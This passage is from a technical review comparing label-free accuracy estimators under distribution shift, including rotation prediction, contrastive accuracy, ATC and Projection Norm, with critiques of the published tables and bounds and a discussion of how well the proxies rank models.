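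Yu and colleagues describe Projection Norm as the only method with non-trivial performance, but its predicted error of 28% for a classifier that is always wrong would still badly mislead a user. On the weakest attack, it was the least accurate estimator, predicting an error of 7.2% when the true error was 31.4%. The other estimators predicted between 14.6% and 19.3%.

Projection Norm's lead over the other methods nearly disappeared when Xie and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023. Its mean squared error, averaged over all attack strengths, was 0.432 in Yu and colleagues' test (an RMSE of 66 points) and 0.847 in the new one (92 points, compared with 95 for ATC). The Dispersion Score did even worse, because it predicts higher accuracy when groups of images are further apart, and an attack pushes the groups apart while moving images into the wrong ones. Neither test included rotation prediction.

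### From corruptions to natural shifts on ImageNet

Guillory and colleagues tested whether lines fitted on some test sets correctly predict accuracy on others. They used twelve networks trained on ImageNet, ranging from AlexNet to large ResNets and including networks trained to resist corruption.

For each network, they fitted lines on eleven kinds of corruption, including noise, fog and JPEG compression. They then applied the lines to eight other kinds, mostly blurs, and to six natural test sets. Three of the natural sets were versions of ImageNet-V2, and the others contained video frames, sketches and artistic renditions of objects. They kept ImageNet-A separate because its images had been chosen to make a classifier fail.

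The table gives the mean absolute error over networks and test sets, in percentage points. Its first row shows the error of assuming that accuracy has not changed. "DoC without a line" is the estimate $a_0 - \mathrm{DoC}$.

| Estimator | Other corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in accuracy | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Rotation | 9.3 | 11.5 | 66.5 |
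| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| DoC without a line | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| DoC with a fitted line | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

On the other corruptions, rotation was the only fitted estimator that did worse than average confidence. It also did worse than average confidence on natural shifts, where the fitted difference of confidences had roughly half the error of average confidence. Guillory and colleagues' supplementary table lists the error of average confidence on natural shifts as 8.7 points instead of 9.2, which puts rotation slightly further behind.

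Estimators that did well on corruptions did not always do well on natural shifts. Fréchet distance tied for the best result on new corruptions but was almost as far off as rotation on natural shifts. The gap was larger for one version of an estimator that trains a small classifier to tell new images from old ones and predicts lower accuracy the more easily the classifier can do so. Its error was 5.2 points on new corruptions and 33.5 on natural shifts, where assuming no change in accuracy would have been more accurate.

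Rotation's error on natural shifts also depended heavily on which corruptions Guillory and colleagues used to fit the lines. When they used the blurs and related corruptions instead, rotation's error rose from 11.5 to 18.9 points, while the error for difference of confidences rose only from 5.0 to 6.6. A user has no labels from the new environment, so they could not tell which group of corruptions gives the better line.

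Part of the problem therefore seems to be how the fitted lines convert rotation accuracy into an estimate of classifier accuracy. Guillory and colleagues also fitted lines on the natural test sets and applied them to corruptions. Rotation then had an error of 5.9 points on the group with noise, fog and compression, compared with 7.0 for the difference of confidences. So rotation accuracy did carry information about these corruptions, even though lines fitted on corruptions converted it badly for natural shifts.

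Guillory and colleagues tested only a linear rotation head on frozen features, so joint training might do better.

The difference of confidences did worse than average confidence on two of the eight other corruptions, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. It also brought no improvement on natural shifts for a network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods for resisting corruption. Guillory and colleagues suggest that such training makes corruptions a poor basis for the fit. On ImageNet-A, the best estimate was off by 39 points, or by 29 when they fitted the lines on natural shifts, so no estimator in the comparison could be trusted there.

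### Paintings, product pictures and new kinds of animal

Rotation did much better in Xie and colleagues' tests on natural shifts. They used PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object; Office-31, which has pictures of office equipment from three sources; and Office-Home, which has household and office objects in four styles. The 2024 paper also covers subpopulation shifts, in which each class contains different subclasses in training and testing. For example, a network might be trained on some breeds in the class "dog" and tested on others. For these shifts, Xie and colleagues used Entity-13, Entity-30 and Living-17 and added corruptions to the images.

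The table gives R squared averaged over three networks.

| Collection | Rotation | Average confidence | ATC | Projection Norm | Dispersion Score | GdScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.850 | 0.437 | 0.486 | 0.294 | 0.855 | – |
| Office-31 | 0.567 | 0.494 | 0.594 | 0.162 | 0.837 | 0.608 |
| Office-Home | 0.832 | 0.769 | 0.481 | 0.136 | 0.853 | 0.838 |
| Entity-13 | 0.933 | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.949 | 0.839 | 0.966 |
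| Entity-30 | 0.955 | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.949 | 0.880 | 0.959 |
| Living-17 | 0.897 | 0.907 | 0.948 | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.930 |

On PACS and Office-Home, rotation prediction nearly matched the best estimator and was far ahead of ATC and Projection Norm. It also did well on the subpopulation shifts, including a fourth collection, Nonliving-26, where its R squared was about 0.91. Xie and colleagues describe it as good under natural shift and much weaker under synthetic shift, but it did poorly on both in Guillory and colleagues' experiment.

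Rotation can do well on Xie and colleagues' test and badly on Guillory and colleagues' because the two tests measure different things. Xie and colleagues computed R squared from the test sets themselves, as if a user could fit the line on the new environments. This shows whether rotation accuracy carries information about those environments. Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on corruptions, as a user without labels would have to, and measured the resulting error.

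The rotation heads probably differed as well. The 2024 paper says that the rotation classifier should be learned during pre-training, which suggests joint training, whereas Guillory and colleagues used frozen features. None of these papers takes a jointly trained network, fits the line on synthetic sets and reports errors in percentage points on natural shifts from ImageNet. An experiment that did all three would distinguish between the two explanations.

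The natural-shift results also come from very few test sets. Xie and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each Office-31 source and each Office-Home style, and presumably tested it on the others. That gives 6 points for Office-31 and 12 for Office-Home, and the published rank correlations are consistent with these counts. The Office-Home result is firmer. If the points are independent, its R squared of 0.832 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.71 to 0.98, while the Office-31 R squared of 0.567 is compatible with one from about −0.15 to 0.97.

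The points also mix several classifiers, although each classifier needs its own line. This could unfairly disadvantage some estimators. Projection Norm's distance may depend on how many images are available and how long the network trains on them, so its values may not be comparable between classifiers. Rotation accuracy and average confidence at least always lie between 0 and 1. The mixing and the small size of these collections may partly explain why Projection Norm performs so much worse on them.

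The 2024 paper also reports an R squared of 0.910 for rotation on Koh and colleagues' lymph-node slides. The rank correlations published for this collection are all 0.5 or 1, the only positive values possible with three test sets. Three points are too few to show whether rotation works on tissue, so the earlier concern that such slides have no natural top still stands.

### Missing and unequal classes

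In another experiment in the 2023 paper, Xie and colleagues used new images in which some classes had up to 100 times as many images as others, and aimed to estimate accuracy as if the classes were balanced. Rotation's R squared fell from 0.840 to 0.794 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.897 to 0.849 on CIFAR-100-C. ATC's R squared fell by about as much on CIFAR-10-C and half as much on CIFAR-100-C, and remained higher than rotation's on both. The Dispersion Score's R squared hardly changed because the score weights each group by its size; without the weights, its R squared for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C fell from 0.959 to 0.675.

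In another experiment they kept only the first half of the classes. Averaged over two networks, rotation's R squared fell from 0.829 to 0.649 on CIFAR-10-C but stayed near 0.9 on CIFAR-100-C. The five CIFAR-10 classes they kept include aeroplanes, whose orientation Sun and colleagues found hard to judge, so these images may suit rotation prediction less well. With only five classes, the choice of classes matters a good deal.

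### Which estimator does best

Each of the four papers introduced an estimator and reported that it did best overall. These rankings deserve some scepticism because researchers usually put more effort into their own method than into the ones they compare it with. For instance, Xie and colleagues chose GdScore's exponent $p$ after trying several values on corrupted CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet images, which they also used in their main comparison. GdScore's results also depend on its confidence threshold. On Office-31, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced R squared for a ResNet-18 from 0.667 to 0.114.

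New estimators have also done worse in later papers than in their original ones. Projection Norm led in Yu and colleagues' tests but later had an R squared below 0.3 on PACS, Office-31 and Office-Home. The Dispersion Score's R squared on Office-Home was 0.853 in the 2023 paper and 0.431 in the 2024 one. The 2023 paper normalised the features for its natural-shift tests, which may explain the difference, but a user without labels would not know which version to trust.

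Comparisons between older methods are more trustworthy because the people who ran them had no stake in either method. Average confidence and ATC beat rotation on corrupted CIFAR images in both groups' tests, and average confidence also beat it on ImageNet with less work. Rotation's best results were on PACS, Office-Home and two of the subpopulation collections. The 2024 results for rotation largely repeat the 2023 ones where the two papers overlap, so they do not independently confirm them.

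GdScore had the highest average R squared on most of the eleven collections in its paper's main comparison, but that comparison left out the nuclear norm. In a supplementary test, the nuclear norm did better than GdScore on Entity-13 and Entity-30 (0.985 and 0.981) and worse on Office-Home (0.730 against GdScore's 0.838). Neither estimator was best on every collection in 2024, and these comparisons don't show which estimator is best in 2026.

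## Do other self-supervised tasks make better proxies?

A contrastive task, in which the network has to find an altered copy of an image among copies of many other images, may be a better proxy than rotation. Estimates based on the network's score on this task came much closer to true accuracy on real test sets than rotation-based estimates did. But the published comparison used different classifiers, and the theorem behind the method does not cover images from a new environment. Jigsaw puzzles did slightly worse than rotation. Nobody seems to have built an accuracy estimator from image reconstruction or language modelling.

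### What the second task has to satisfy

The second task has to leave the network and its classification accuracy largely unchanged, and it also has to suit the images. Deng and colleagues require it to be well defined and nontrivial.

A task is well defined if each image has one correct answer that the network could in principle find. Rotation prediction is not well defined for pictures of balls. A task is trivial if the network can solve it without recognising anything. For example, a network could tell whether a program has turned a photograph grey by checking whether each pixel's red, green and blue values are equal. It would score nearly 100% in almost any environment, so its score would not indicate classification accuracy.

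### Jigsaw puzzles and colourisation

In a jigsaw task, a program cuts an image into pieces and shuffles them, and the network predicts how they were arranged. Deng and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with this task in place of rotation. The table gives Pearson's correlation between self-supervised task accuracy and classification accuracy across the synthetic test sets, and the percentage of ordinary test images classified correctly.

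| Network | Rotation: correlation | Jigsaw: correlation | Rotation: accuracy | Jigsaw: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 92.84 | 90.90 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 93.73 | 91.81 |

The jigsaw lines leave 8% to 9% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, about twice as much as the rotation lines, although the correlations look similar. If accuracy again has a standard deviation of 15 points across test sets, a test set's accuracy is typically about 4.4 points from the jigsaw line and 3.1 points from the rotation line.

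Small images may put the jigsaw task at a disadvantage. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so cutting it into a three-by-three grid leaves pieces about ten pixels across, which show very little. Deng and colleagues do not describe their grid or try the task on larger photographs.

In colourisation, the network predicts a photograph's colours from a grey version of it. Deng and colleagues dropped this task after preliminary experiments because removing the colours made classification training unstable. They did not report a correlation for it.

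### Finding an altered copy in a crowd

CAME, the method of Peng and colleagues, uses the contrastive task from SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two copies of each image in a batch of $B$ and alters every copy with a random crop, a random colour change and some blur. Given one copy, the network has to find the other copy of the same image among the remaining $2B-1$ copies.

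A small extra network called the projection head turns the features of copy $i$ into a vector $z_i$. If copy $j$ is its partner, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and the temperature $\tau$ controls how heavily the loss penalises close rivals. *Contrastive Learning as Kernel Approximation* (2023) treats each such term as the loss of a classification problem with $2B-1$ classes. A network that guesses is therefore right once in $2B-1$ tries, compared with once in four for rotation.

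Peng and colleagues train the backbone on the class loss plus $\lambda$ times a contrastive loss of this kind. They make 400 synthetic test sets in much the same way as Deng and colleagues. On each set they measure classification accuracy and contrastive accuracy, which is the share of images whose altered copy the network picks out correctly. They then fit a straight line relating the two accuracies.

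| Collection | Contrastive: Pearson | Contrastive: rank | Rotation: Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.948 | 0.954 | above 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.950 |
| COCO | 0.898 | 0.962 | 0.883 |

The rotation column comes from Deng and colleagues. Peng and colleagues list rotation's 0.981 on CIFAR-10 and 0.950 on CIFAR-100 as rank correlations, but both are Pearson values. The mistake may come from a caption in which Deng and colleagues call their CIFAR-100 values rank correlations.

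The COCO figures are also in doubt. Peng and colleagues write that Pearson's correlation was above 0.937 and the rank correlation above 0.898 on every collection, but their table gives a Pearson correlation of 0.898 on COCO. They may have swapped the two correlation columns, since several of their other tables give the CIFAR-10 values the other way round. If so, the Pearson correlation for contrastive accuracy on COCO is 0.962, far above rotation's 0.883; otherwise the two tasks are nearly level. On CIFAR-10, contrastive accuracy was less closely correlated with classifier accuracy than rotation accuracy was, either way.

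### Errors on unseen test sets

The contrastive estimates did far better on real test sets than these correlations suggest. The table gives accuracies in percent and errors in percentage points. ATC is the estimator that counts the images on which the classifier's certainty is above a threshold learned on the original source.

| Test set | True accuracy | Contrastive estimate | Contrastive error | Rotation error | ATC error |
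|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 23.42 | 23.94 | 0.52 | 1.78 | 3.14 (average with USPS) |
| USPS | 88.64 | 88.40 | 0.24 | 12.42 | – |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 80.80 | 80.31 | 0.49 | 3.74 | 2.99 |
| Caltech | 96.08 | 96.88 | 0.80 | 1.91 | – |
| Pascal | 85.04 | 85.89 | 0.85 | 2.86 | – |
| ImageNet (12 classes) | 82.66 | 83.47 | 0.81 | 3.15 | – |
| CIFAR-10-C | 73.71 | 74.55 | 0.84 | 1.99 | 4.21 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 48.04 | 45.70 | 2.34 | – | 4.72 |
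| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 40.41 | 42.51 | 2.50 | 8.21 | 5.00 |

Peng and colleagues calculate that their method reduces the error of the best earlier method by about 47% on average. The results on the three photograph sets are especially encouraging. Rotation did no better there than guessing the sets' average accuracy for all three, but the contrastive estimates cover the same 13-point range as the true accuracies and put the sets in the right order.

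But the contrastive and rotation errors belong to different classifiers. On the six single test sets, the rotation errors match those of Deng and colleagues to the last digit, so Peng and colleagues evidently copied them instead of testing rotation on their own network. Their classifier labeled 88.64% of USPS digits correctly, while the one in the rotation experiment labeled 65.52% correctly. The error a rotation line would have had on the better classifier is unknown. A fair test would attach both heads to one backbone and fit both lines on the same synthetic sets.

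The errors reported for corrupted collections may understate how far off the estimates are on individual test sets. CIFAR-10-C consists of 75 test sets, and its error of 0.84 is exactly the difference between the average estimate and the average true accuracy. The CIFAR-100-C error also equals the difference between the two averages. If Peng and colleagues computed the errors this way, an estimate 10 points too high on fog would cancel out one 10 points too low on noise. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, however, the averages differ by 2.10 points, while the published error is 2.50.

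They also don't make clear exactly what they put into the fitted line. They write that they use a "soft version" of both accuracies, based on probabilities, but their formulas count right and wrong answers. A line through the published contrastive accuracies and estimates for Caltech and ImageNet would give 86.21% for Pascal, but the published estimate is 85.89%. Rounding can't explain the difference, which is small but more than a third of the reported error.

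These errors are surprisingly small given the correlations. If the standard deviation is 15 points, as before, a correlation of 0.953 implies a typical distance of about 4.5 points from the line, yet all six single test sets came within 0.9 points. The synthetic sets may scatter less around the line at the accuracies that matter here, or they may vary much less than I assumed. Luck and the choice of settings could also have contributed.

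### How much depends on the settings

Peng and colleagues varied the settings on CIFAR-10 and recorded the correlation across synthetic sets, along with an error. In the main configuration, this error is the one for CIFAR-10.1.

| Change from the main configuration | Pearson's correlation | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (DenseNet-40-12, SimCLR's alterations) | 0.957 | 0.49 |
| Other random seeds (two runs) | 0.869 and 0.892 | 0.51 and 0.65 |
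| Other networks (four) | 0.816 to 0.863 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Alterations from other contrastive methods (three) | 0.868 to 0.922 | 0.59 to 1.20 |
| Contrastive training first, classification afterwards | 0.900 | 1.00 |

The main configuration has the highest correlation and the lowest error in every row. Changing only the random seed lowers the correlation to well below 0.957, and with other networks it is far below rotation's range of 0.975 to 0.990 on the same collection. A correlation of 0.816 leaves a third of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

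The errors are still low, which is encouraging for the method, but one test set is weak evidence because a poorly determined line can still pass close to one point. Choosing settings by their error on CIFAR-10.1 would also require labels that a real user doesn't have. Peng and colleagues kept SimCLR's standard values for cropping, colour changes and temperature, so they may have had little tuning to do there. They also tried contrastive weights $\lambda$ of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, which gave errors of 0.71, 2.87, 0.91 and 0.49 points. The error neither rises nor falls steadily with the weight, so a user would have trouble choosing a weight without labels.

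It is still unclear whether the contrastive task harms classification. Peng and colleagues compared their jointly trained classifiers with those of Deng and Zheng and concluded that it does not. Their classifiers were much better on USPS and somewhat better on Caltech, but worse on SVHN, Pascal and ImageNet, with a gap of 6.2 points on ImageNet. The comparison leaves out CIFAR-10.1, where their DenseNet-40-12 was 7.4 points less accurate than the same type of network trained with rotation. With a contrastive weight as low as 0.001, other differences in training could easily explain these results. Training the same network with and without the contrastive task, as Deng and colleagues did for rotation, would answer the question.

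### Batch size and alterations

The number of candidates in the contrastive task depends on the batch size, so a larger batch makes the task harder even with the same images and network.

Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, worked out how accuracy depends on the number of candidates. They were interested in problems such as recognising a face among more people, but the formula also fits this task approximately. Let $U$ be the probability that an image's true partner scores higher than one randomly chosen rival. If the rivals are independent, the partner beats all $k-1$ of them with probability $U^{k-1}$, and the average accuracy is

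$$\mathbb{E}\left[U^{k-1}\right] = 1-(k-1)\int_0^1 D(u)\,u^{k-2}\,du,$$

where $D$ is the cumulative distribution of $U$ across images. SimCLR's rivals come in pairs made from the same image, so they are not quite independent.

Suppose that, for every image, the partner beats a random rival 99.9% of the time in one environment and 99.5% in another. The table gives the resulting contrastive accuracies.

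| Environment | Batch of 32 images | Batch of 256 images |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% against one rival | 94.0% | 60.0% |
| 99.5% against one rival | 73.3% | 7.8% |

The gap between the environments is 21 points with the small batch and 52 with the large one. A user therefore needs to keep the batch size used to fit the line and leave out an incomplete last batch. Peng and colleagues do not state their batch size alongside these results, which makes their contrastive accuracies hard to reproduce.

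Contrastive accuracy also depends on which images share a batch. A wildlife camera may take thirty pictures of the same deer in a minute. If they are all in one batch, the model has to tell each picture apart from 29 near-identical ones, and contrastive accuracy drops although the deer is no harder to recognise. Shuffling the pictures helps only if the camera has also photographed enough other scenes.

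Contrastive accuracy also has no common scale across collections. On USPS, a contrastive accuracy of 42.98% went with a classification accuracy of 88.64%, while on CIFAR-100-C the averages were 98.74% and 48.04%. The estimate is fragile when the network solves the contrastive task almost perfectly even on corrupted images. If the classifier gets 70% right on clean CIFAR-100 images, the line has to rise from 46% to 70% within the remaining 1.26 points of contrastive accuracy, so its slope must be at least 19. With 10,000 images, the sampling error of contrastive accuracy is only about 0.11 points, but that slope turns it into an error of about 2 points in the estimated classification accuracy.

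The difficulty of the task also depends on the alterations. Chen and colleagues found that with a single kind of alteration, networks could match copies almost perfectly but learned poor features. With cropping alone, a network can match copies by colour, because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, which are enough to tell it apart from other photographs. Random colour changes block this shortcut. In the same experiments, replacing the weakest colour changes with the strongest ones plus blur raised the contrastive network's accuracy from 59.6% to 64.5%, but lowered the accuracy of an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 77.0% to 75.4%. An alteration that makes contrastive accuracy more informative may therefore make the classifier less accurate.

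In *Chaos is a Ladder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the share of altered copies whose nearest neighbour comes from a different image, a measure very similar to contrastive accuracy. With weak alterations, this share quickly fell to zero during training, so the matching was nearly perfect, but classification accuracy stayed poor. They concluded that the share by itself does not indicate classification accuracy. They compared networks trained with different alterations rather than one network in different environments, so their result doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues.

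### The bound behind the method

Peng and colleagues justify their method with a theorem from the same paper by Wang and colleagues. It concerns a simple classifier that has no trained class head. The weights for class $k$ are the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of that class, where every image's feature vector $f(x)$ has length 1. Let $\mathcal{L}^{\mu}_{\text{CE}}$ be the cross-entropy loss of this class-mean classifier, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}$ the contrastive loss with $M$ rivals per image, $K$ the number of classes and $f^\star$ the network that minimises the contrastive loss. Then

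$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}(f^\star) - O(M^{-1/2}) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}^{\mu}_{\text{CE}}(f^\star) + \log\frac{M}{K} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}(f^\star) + O(M^{-1/2}).$$

With many rivals, the classification loss is almost fixed by the contrastive loss, which needs no labels. Peng and colleagues take this to hold for any unseen test distribution. But the theorem holds only for the minimiser $f^\star$, and only under these assumptions:

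- Altering an image never changes its class.
- The images of each class form a connected chain, in which neighbours can look identical once altered. Two different cars, for instance, can both be cropped to a wheel.
- The network gives all altered copies of one image exactly the same features.

A network trained at one hospital does not minimise the contrastive loss on slides from another, so this theorem doesn't cover a shifted test set. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for any network, which needs only the assumption about classes. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, give a version with explicit constants. Let $V$ be the variance of the features within a class and $\alpha$ the largest allowed probability that two copies of an image differ in class. With both losses rescaled to remove the $\log(M/K)$ term, and equally common classes,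 the classification loss exceeds the contrastive loss by at most

$$2\sqrt{V} + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}},$$

and falls below it by at most this amount plus $V/2$.

This bound can apply to a shifted test set, but it is too loose to be of much use. With ten classes, the class-mean loss is about 1.38 if every class has shrunk to a single point and the points are as far apart as possible, and 2.30 if the class averages coincide and the classifier can only guess. These two values are only 0.93 apart, but even with fairly favourable values of $\alpha = 0$, $V = 0.1$ and 510 rivals, the bound allows an interval 1.56 wide.

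Zhang and colleagues also replace the variance with $D\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the features of two copies of an image and $D$ measures how long the chains within a class are. A user could estimate $\varepsilon$ from unlabelled images, but finding $D$ requires the missing labels because it depends on which images share a class.

None of these bounds covers the class head a user has deployed. The class averages $\mu_k$ are those of the new images, and computing them requires labels. Suppose a new camera changes every feature vector from $f(x)$ to $Qf(x)$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, which turns all the vectors together and preserves the angles between them. The contrastive loss depends only on those angles, so it doesn't change. The class-mean loss doesn't change either, because the class averages turn with the features. But the trained class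 head keeps its old weights and may misclassify almost every image. Liu and colleagues' half-moon experiment showed this kind of failure.

In CAME, the contrastive task has its own trained head, so this kind of turn would probably disrupt the matching too, and contrastive accuracy might fall along with classification accuracy. That would be a reason to expect a correlation, but it is the same shared-features argument that applies to rotation prediction, and it does not depend on the theorem.

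Another difficulty is that the theorem relates two losses, while CAME relates two accuracies. Wang and colleagues show that under their assumptions, $f^\star$ gives all images of a class the same features. The class-mean classifier can then be perfect, but the features don't distinguish an image's partner from any other image of that class. With ten equally common classes and 510 rivals, about 51 rivals would tie with the partner, and contrastive accuracy would be about 2%. If instead altered copies of different images never look alike, a network can minimise the contrastive loss by scattering the images at random while keeping each image's copies together. Its contrastive accuracy is then perfect, but its classification accuracy is close to guessing. Joint training with class labels makes both extremes unlikely on the training data, but the case for contrastive accuracy still rests on the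 experiments rather than the theorem.

### Filling in missing patches and words

In masked image modelling, a network reconstructs hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. The reconstruction error can be computed without labels, so it could in principle serve as a proxy, but there seems to be no published accuracy estimator based on it.

The closest work addresses related problems. *MOODv2* (2024) uses features learned by masked image modelling to detect images unlike the training data. A classifier that recognises cats by a shortcut such as pointed ears will call a fox a cat, and learning to reconstruct whole images is meant to discourage such shortcuts. In its comparison, reconstruction did better than ordinary classification or contrastive learning. But detecting unusual images is different from estimating accuracy, as Caltech's plain backgrounds showed for feature distance. *Masked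 Gamma-SSL* (2024) is closer to accuracy estimation. It uses masking to learn which pixels a network is likely to label wrongly when dividing a scene into regions. Its uncertainty estimates were best when it had trained on unlabelled images from the same domain as the test images. However, it aims to reject doubtful pixels, and it is scored on how well it finds them, not on how closely it estimates overall accuracy.

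Reconstruction error might also fall as classification accuracy falls. Blurring a photograph makes the object harder to recognise, but it smooths the hidden patches, which probably makes them easier to fill in. Noise would also lower accuracy, but it would raise reconstruction error because it can't be predicted. A single line relating reconstruction error to accuracy could not then fit both corruptions.

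For text, the natural counterpart is predicting hidden words. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) hides each token (a word or part of a word) in turn and records the probability that the model gives to the correct one. For a collection of $N$ tokens, the pseudo-perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid \text{the rest of its sentence})\right).$$

A pseudo-perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a value of 10. Pseudo-perplexity varies smoothly, whereas the share of hidden tokens predicted correctly fluctuates with the random choice of tokens to hide. When adjusted for vocabulary differences, it correlated with how well a model had adapted to a subject area and with results in speech recognition and translation.

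No study seems to fit a line from perplexity to classification accuracy and test it on new collections of text. Two studies come somewhat close. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (2024) found that pseudo-perplexity fell as accuracy rose on naturally written test sentences, but smaller models often had lower perplexity, so a low value does not identify the better model. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) added to each text a short phrase giving its correct label, such as "very pleased" after a favourable review, and then reversed the label. Average perplexity was clearly lower with the correct phrase, but reversing the label made much less difference when the phrase was an irrelevant one about colours. Perplexity can therefore reflect whether a label fits a text, but this experiment needed the correct labels.

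A proxy based on perplexity would probably have the same weakness as distance measures. Reviews of surgical equipment are full of rare words, which a general language model predicts badly, but "it broke on the first day" is as easy to classify in one of them as in a review of a toaster.

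## Can the proxy tell which of several models is better?

Rotation accuracy seems to be a poor guide for choosing between classifiers trained jointly on classification and rotation prediction, although the published figures cover only a few networks. It has worked much better for comparing backbones that were trained without rotation prediction and given a small rotation head afterwards. Effective invariance, which measures whether a classifier gives the same answer when an image is rotated, has tracked accuracy both across models and across test sets.

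The regression line describes how one model's accuracy changes from one test set to another. A hospital with three candidate classifiers and one collection of unlabelled slides needs to know something else, namely which classifier is most accurate on those slides. Write $p_{m,t}$ for the rotation accuracy of model $m$ on test set $t$, and $e_{m,t}$ for the distance of that test set from the model's line. Then

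$$a_{m,t} = w_{0,m} + w_{1,m}\,p_{m,t} + e_{m,t}.$$

If two models have the same slope $w_1$, their accuracies on test set $t$ differ by

$$a_{1,t} - a_{2,t} = (w_{0,1} - w_{0,2}) + w_1(p_{1,t} - p_{2,t}) + (e_{1,t} - e_{2,t}).$$

A high correlation within each model means the distances $e$ are small compared with the spread of accuracies. It does not limit the gap between the intercepts, $w_{0,1} - w_{0,2}$, which can be large enough to reverse the order of the models.

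### Five networks on one test set

Deng and colleagues published both accuracies for five jointly trained networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. The last column gives each network's correlation across the synthetic test sets.

| Network | Classification accuracy (%) | Rotation accuracy (%) | Correlation within the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 92.53 | 91.32 | 0.990 |
| VGG-19 | 92.51 | 92.07 | 0.987 |
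| ResNet-26 | 92.84 | 87.84 | 0.975 |
| ResNet-44 | 93.73 | 88.81 | 0.981 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 94.75 | 91.28 | 0.981 |

They did not compute the correlation between rotation accuracy and classification accuracy across the five networks, but their figures give a Pearson correlation of −0.04 and a rank correlation of −0.6. VGG-19 has the highest rotation accuracy and the lowest classification accuracy. Rotation accuracy puts only three of the ten pairs of networks in the right order.

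All three of those pairs are among the two ResNets and the DenseNet. Without the VGG networks, the correlation is 0.98, so rotation accuracy may show which model is better within some groups of similar designs. But a correlation across only three networks can easily be high by chance, and the pattern doesn't hold for the same three on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-44 is slightly better than DenseNet-40-12 at rotation (75.60% against 75.20%) but 3.2 points worse at classification.

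Five networks are also too few to establish that the two accuracies are unrelated across models. With so few, a correlation of −0.04 is compatible with a true value from about −0.89 to 0.87, and these networks' classification accuracies differ by at most 2.2 percentage points. Still, the example shows that a correlation above 0.97 within every network doesn't guarantee a useful ranking of the networks.

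Using one network's line to estimate the accuracy of others can rank them incorrectly. The earlier illustrative line for DenseNet-40-12 would give accuracies of 95.8% for VGG-19 and 90.4% for ResNet-26, but ResNet-26 is 0.3 points more accurate than VGG-19.

A user could instead fit a line for each candidate and compare the estimates. If each estimate has a typical error $\sigma$ and the two errors have correlation $c$, the typical error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. With $\sigma = 3.2$ points, this is 4.5 points for independent errors and 2.0 points for $c = 0.8$. Some of the error probably cancels, because a test set that is much harder to classify than others with the same rotation score may be harder for every network. But even 2.0 points is almost as large as the range across the five networks.

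The user could also simply choose the classifier that is most accurate on labelled images from the original source, since fitting the lines already requires those images. To improve on this method, rotation accuracy would have to detect when the classifiers' ranking changes at the new site, which Deng and colleagues did not test.

### Rotation accuracy on frozen features

Before the accuracy-estimation work, Reed, Metzger and colleagues (2020) used rotation prediction to compare backbones in *SelfAugment*. They wanted to choose, without labels, the image alterations for contrastive training. They trained ResNet-50 backbones with MoCo, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, varying the alterations and the length of training.

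They then froze each backbone and trained two separate linear heads on its features, one to predict rotation and one to predict the class. The class head needed labels, but only to check whether rotation accuracy had ranked the backbones correctly. They did the same with jigsaw and colourisation heads. The table gives the rank correlation between each task's accuracy and classification accuracy, across 61 backbones each for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 43 for ImageNet.

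| Task | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.966 | 0.948 | 0.986 |
| Jigsaw | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.881 |
| Colourisation | 0.612 | 0.806 | 0.627 |

A rank correlation $\rho$ is easier to judge as the chance of ordering two randomly chosen models correctly. If both accuracies follow bell curves, this chance is

$$P = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right).$$

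The chance that the proxy correctly picks the more accurate of two randomly chosen models is 80% when the rank correlation between the proxy and accuracy is 0.8, 92% when it is 0.966, and 95% when it is 0.986. The chance is lower for two models that are close in accuracy.

Many of the backbones were poor because they had trained only briefly or with a single kind of alteration, and such a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to get. Reed and colleagues therefore also looked at seven backbones for each collection that had been trained more fully, and the average rank correlation was still 0.978. Small differences could still be misleading. On ImageNet, the backbone with the highest rotation accuracy scored 76.7% on rotation, compared with 73.6% for the backbone that classified best, but its classification accuracy was 0.2 points lower.

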